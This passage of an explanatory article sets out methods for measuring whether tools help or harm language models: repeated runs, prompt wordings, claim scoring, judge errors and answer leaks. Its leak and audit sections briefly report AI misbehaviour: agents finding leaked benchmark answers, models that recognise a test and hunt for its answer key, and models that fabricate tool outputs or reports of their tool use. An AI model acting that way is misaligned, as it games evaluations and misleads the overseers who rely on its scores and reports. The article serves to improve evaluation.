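Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, with or without the tool. If the developer runs the model once with the tool and once without it, there is a 25% chance of a gain and a 25% chance of a harm, even though the tool doesn't affect accuracy. With 200 such questions, chance alone would produce about 50 gains and 50 harms. All 50 harms in the 1,000-question example could therefore be due to chance.

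These false gains and harms cancel on average, so they don't bias the net effect, but they make the tool look more disruptive than it is. Running the tool-off arm twice shows how many changes to expect by chance, a check that *ReVision* lacked.

Zhao, Wang and Yang (2026), in *R²*, ran each question five times with a cropping tool and five times without, then sorted the questions by these rules:

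| Class | Right with the tool | Right without it | Runs with a tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-independent | at least 4 | at least 4 | any |
| Tool-beneficial | at least 4 | at most 2 | at least 3 |
| Challenging | at most 1 | at most 1 | any |
| Tool-harmful | at most 2 | at least 4 | at least 3 |
| Ambiguous | all other cases | | |

Five runs reduce the effect of luck but don't remove it. The coin-toss question above still has up to a 9.4% chance of being classed as tool-harmful, and the same chance of being classed as tool-beneficial.

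Zhao and colleagues classified questions from seven image tests using Qwen3-VL-8B. At most 12.4% of the questions in any test were tool-beneficial, and at most 3.2% were tool-harmful. On HRBench-4K, which uses high-resolution images, 67.5% of the questions were tool-independent. Scores on such a test mostly reflect questions that the model can answer without its tool.

With the tool, the model's average accuracy on the seven tests rose from 57.2% to 63.3%, but on the tool-harmful questions it fell from 88.6% to 36.1%. Part of that drop may result from how the questions were chosen, because the researchers picked them using this model's own failures. They could avoid this by using some runs to sort the questions and other runs to measure the effect.

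Training provides stronger evidence that tool calls do harm on these questions. Zhao and colleagues trained two versions of the model in the same way, except that one also learned to avoid redundant calls. Average accuracy was almost the same, at 68.0% and 68.1%, but on the tool-harmful questions the version that avoided redundant calls scored 61.5% and the other 47.6%. A third version, trained to treat every call as redundant, reached 66.9%, but its accuracy on tool-beneficial questions fell from 75.9% to 70.7% because removing calls indiscriminately also removes some that help.

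### The wording of the question

A tool's measured effect can depend on how the prompt is worded, which repeated runs of the same prompt won't show. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski gave each question in five wordings and found that some models called their tools much more often with some wordings than with others. When the prompt asked for only the answer, Qwen2.5-72B called a tool in at most 3% of runs, compared with at least 61% for each of the other four wordings. A developer who tested only that wording would conclude that the tool had almost no effect, when the model was hardly using it.

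Modrzejewski and Radzikowski added an arm that printed the tool's result in the prompt, so that they could separate the decision to call the tool from the use of its result. On molecules, Phi-4 scored 98% in this arm but only 75% when it had to call the tool. It could use the result when given it, but lost accuracy because it often didn't make the call.

About a quarter of the printed results for molecules were also replaced with wrong ones. The models showed no clear ability to reject them. Accuracy fell by up to 26 points across the corrupted tests, close to the largest drop that would occur if the models had accepted every wrong result.

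### Scoring claims as well as answers

A final-answer score doesn't count errors in the rest of a response, such as the unsupported claim about people moving from the villages. The developer should therefore split each response into claims and check separately whether each is true and whether a tool return supports it.

The net effect depends on the number of false claims per answer as well as the error rate per claim, because a model with a search tool may write more. Suppose its answers contain 10 claims without the tool, 4% of them false, and 30 claims with it, 2% of them false. The tool has halved the error rate, but a reader who uses the whole answer now gets an average of 0.6 false claims instead of 0.4.

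Individual claims are also harder to compare across arms, since the two answers to a question may make different claims. The developer can instead count the false claims in each answer and compare the two counts for each question. Treating all 30 claims in an answer as independent would make the result look too certain, because one misread page can make several of them false.

### Auditing the trajectories

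Scores show that an answer changed but not why. When an answer becomes correct with tool use, the developer should check whether the tool supplied the evidence or the model just guessed better. When an answer becomes wrong, the developer should look for the first wrong step. It also helps to check a sample of the answers that stayed right against the log, since a model can give a correct answer with a fabricated report of its tool use.

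*VisualNeedle* used a program to check whether any of a model's crops contained the relevant detail. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced such a crop at similar rates, 77.0% and 77.8%, but answered 31.2% and 56.0% of the questions correctly. GPT-5.4's main problem was therefore probably reading the detail or recognising that it had found it. In successful searches, it made nearly ten more crops after the first one that contained the detail, while Gemini made fewer than two. The measure is lenient, though, because a crop of nearly the whole image would also count.

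When each failed run gets only one label, the order of priority among the labels can affect the counts. Zhang and colleagues use six labels and give each run the first that applies, starting with too few calculations. Allowing several labels per run would avoid undercounting the later ones.

### Answers that leak through search

Many test questions and their answers are on the web, where a model with a search tool can find them. This leak helps the model only when the tool is on, so it inflates the number of gains. If 30 of the 170 gains in the 1,000-question example came from pages with the test's answers, and the model would otherwise have missed those questions, the real net effect would be 90 instead of 120.

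Anthropic corrected its published BrowseComp score for Claude Opus 4.6 after an improved detection program flagged 11 questions that a group of Opus agents had solved in an unintended way. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran the questions again, the agents still solved 8 of them, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic reports that 5 of 11 answers were still correct and the score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

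Rerunning the questions is fairer than marking them all wrong, because a model that found a leaked answer might have solved the question without it. Both corrections are small, but Anthropic's earlier program missed these cases, so the new one may have missed others.

A model may also recognise that it is taking a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Anthropic's correction links to a post about evaluation awareness and BrowseComp. Such a model could search for the test's answer key instead of the facts, and blocking the pages already known to contain answers wouldn't stop it from finding another copy.

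Even without leaks, changes to the web can affect the comparison. If a developer runs one arm in May and another in June, a page may have disappeared or a search engine may rank it differently. It helps to run the arms at the same time and save everything the tools return. A fixed collection of documents, like the one in BrowseComp-Plus, solves the problem more completely and makes it easier to remove leaked answers. But such a collection lacks much of the outdated and contradictory material that a model encounters on the real web.

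### Judges that make mistakes

A language model often grades the answers, and its errors can change the measured effect of a tool. When people checked 1,800 answers in *VisualNeedle*, the automatic grading had accepted 61 wrong answers and rejected only 3 right ones. Accuracy was 47.3% under automatic grading and 44.1% under human review.

If the judge accepts wrong answers at the same rate in both arms, the tool's measured effect will be slightly too small. The judge accepted about 6% of wrong answers, so a true rise of 40 points would be measured as about 37.

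A judge's errors are more misleading when their rates differ between the two arms. Suppose a model gets 10% of questions right with or without a tool, but the judge accepts 6% of its wrong answers with the tool and 2% without it. The tool would then appear to add 3.6 points, more than the rise for Qwen3-VL-235B. This could happen if answers that mention evidence look more convincing to a judge. Chen and colleagues seem to have audited only runs with the tool, so their check can't rule it out. Zhao and colleagues used fixed rules to match answers, which avoids the problem where the questions allow such rules.

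### A fair comparison without the tool

Switching off a model's tool can underestimate how well a model could do without one. For example, Cheng and colleagues' model made up program outputs when it had no interpreter. Its score without the tool measures how badly it performs when the interpreter is taken away, and a model trained to reason in text might do much better.

The right comparison depends on the decision. A developer deciding whether to turn on search in a finished product should compare the same model with search on and off. A developer deciding what kind of model to train should also train a version without tools, on the same problems and with similar computing power.

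When the tool-on and tool-off results come from different models, the effect of the tool is hard to separate from the difference between the models. Zhao and colleagues repeated their classification using Mini-o3, a model trained for visual search, for the tool-on results, and the share of tool-harmful questions on HRBench-8K rose from 2% to 15%. But the tool-off results still came from Qwen3-VL-8B, so some of those questions may be ones that Mini-o3 is worse at answering.

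### A short protocol

A developer could put these precautions together as follows:

1. Choose the questions, several wordings and a range of costs for a false answer before seeing any results. Include questions that the model can answer alone and some that have no answer.
2. Run all six arms with the same model and settings, at least five times each. Add a version trained without tools if the decision is about training.
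3. Save every call and return, and block pages that contain the test's answers.
4. Count right answers, abstentions and wrong answers separately, then check the truth and support of single claims.
5. Have people check some of the judge's verdicts from every arm without knowing which arm each answer came from.
6. Report gains, harms and abstentions that became wrong answers, together with the paired test and the break-even cost. Compare the changes with those between two sets of tool-off runs.
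7. Read a random sample of trajectories, including some in which the answer stayed right.

Running 1,000 questions five times in each of six arms takes 30,000 runs for each wording. That is affordable for short questions but expensive for deep research. A developer could save money by using fewer questions in the arms for missing and unnecessary tools, where the effects have often been large.

None of the studies described so far combines all these parts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski come closest to the full set of arms, with working, placebo and corrupted tools and a tool-off baseline, but they don't score abstentions separately. Chen and colleagues count gains and harms, repeat their main runs and check trajectories, and Zhao and colleagues repeat each question five times per arm, but neither team includes missing or unnecessary tools. OpenAI scored GPT-5's individual claims with browsing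 on and off, but didn't include a placebo or count gains and harms. No study tests one model in all six arms and then reports how the net effect changes with the penalty for a false answer.
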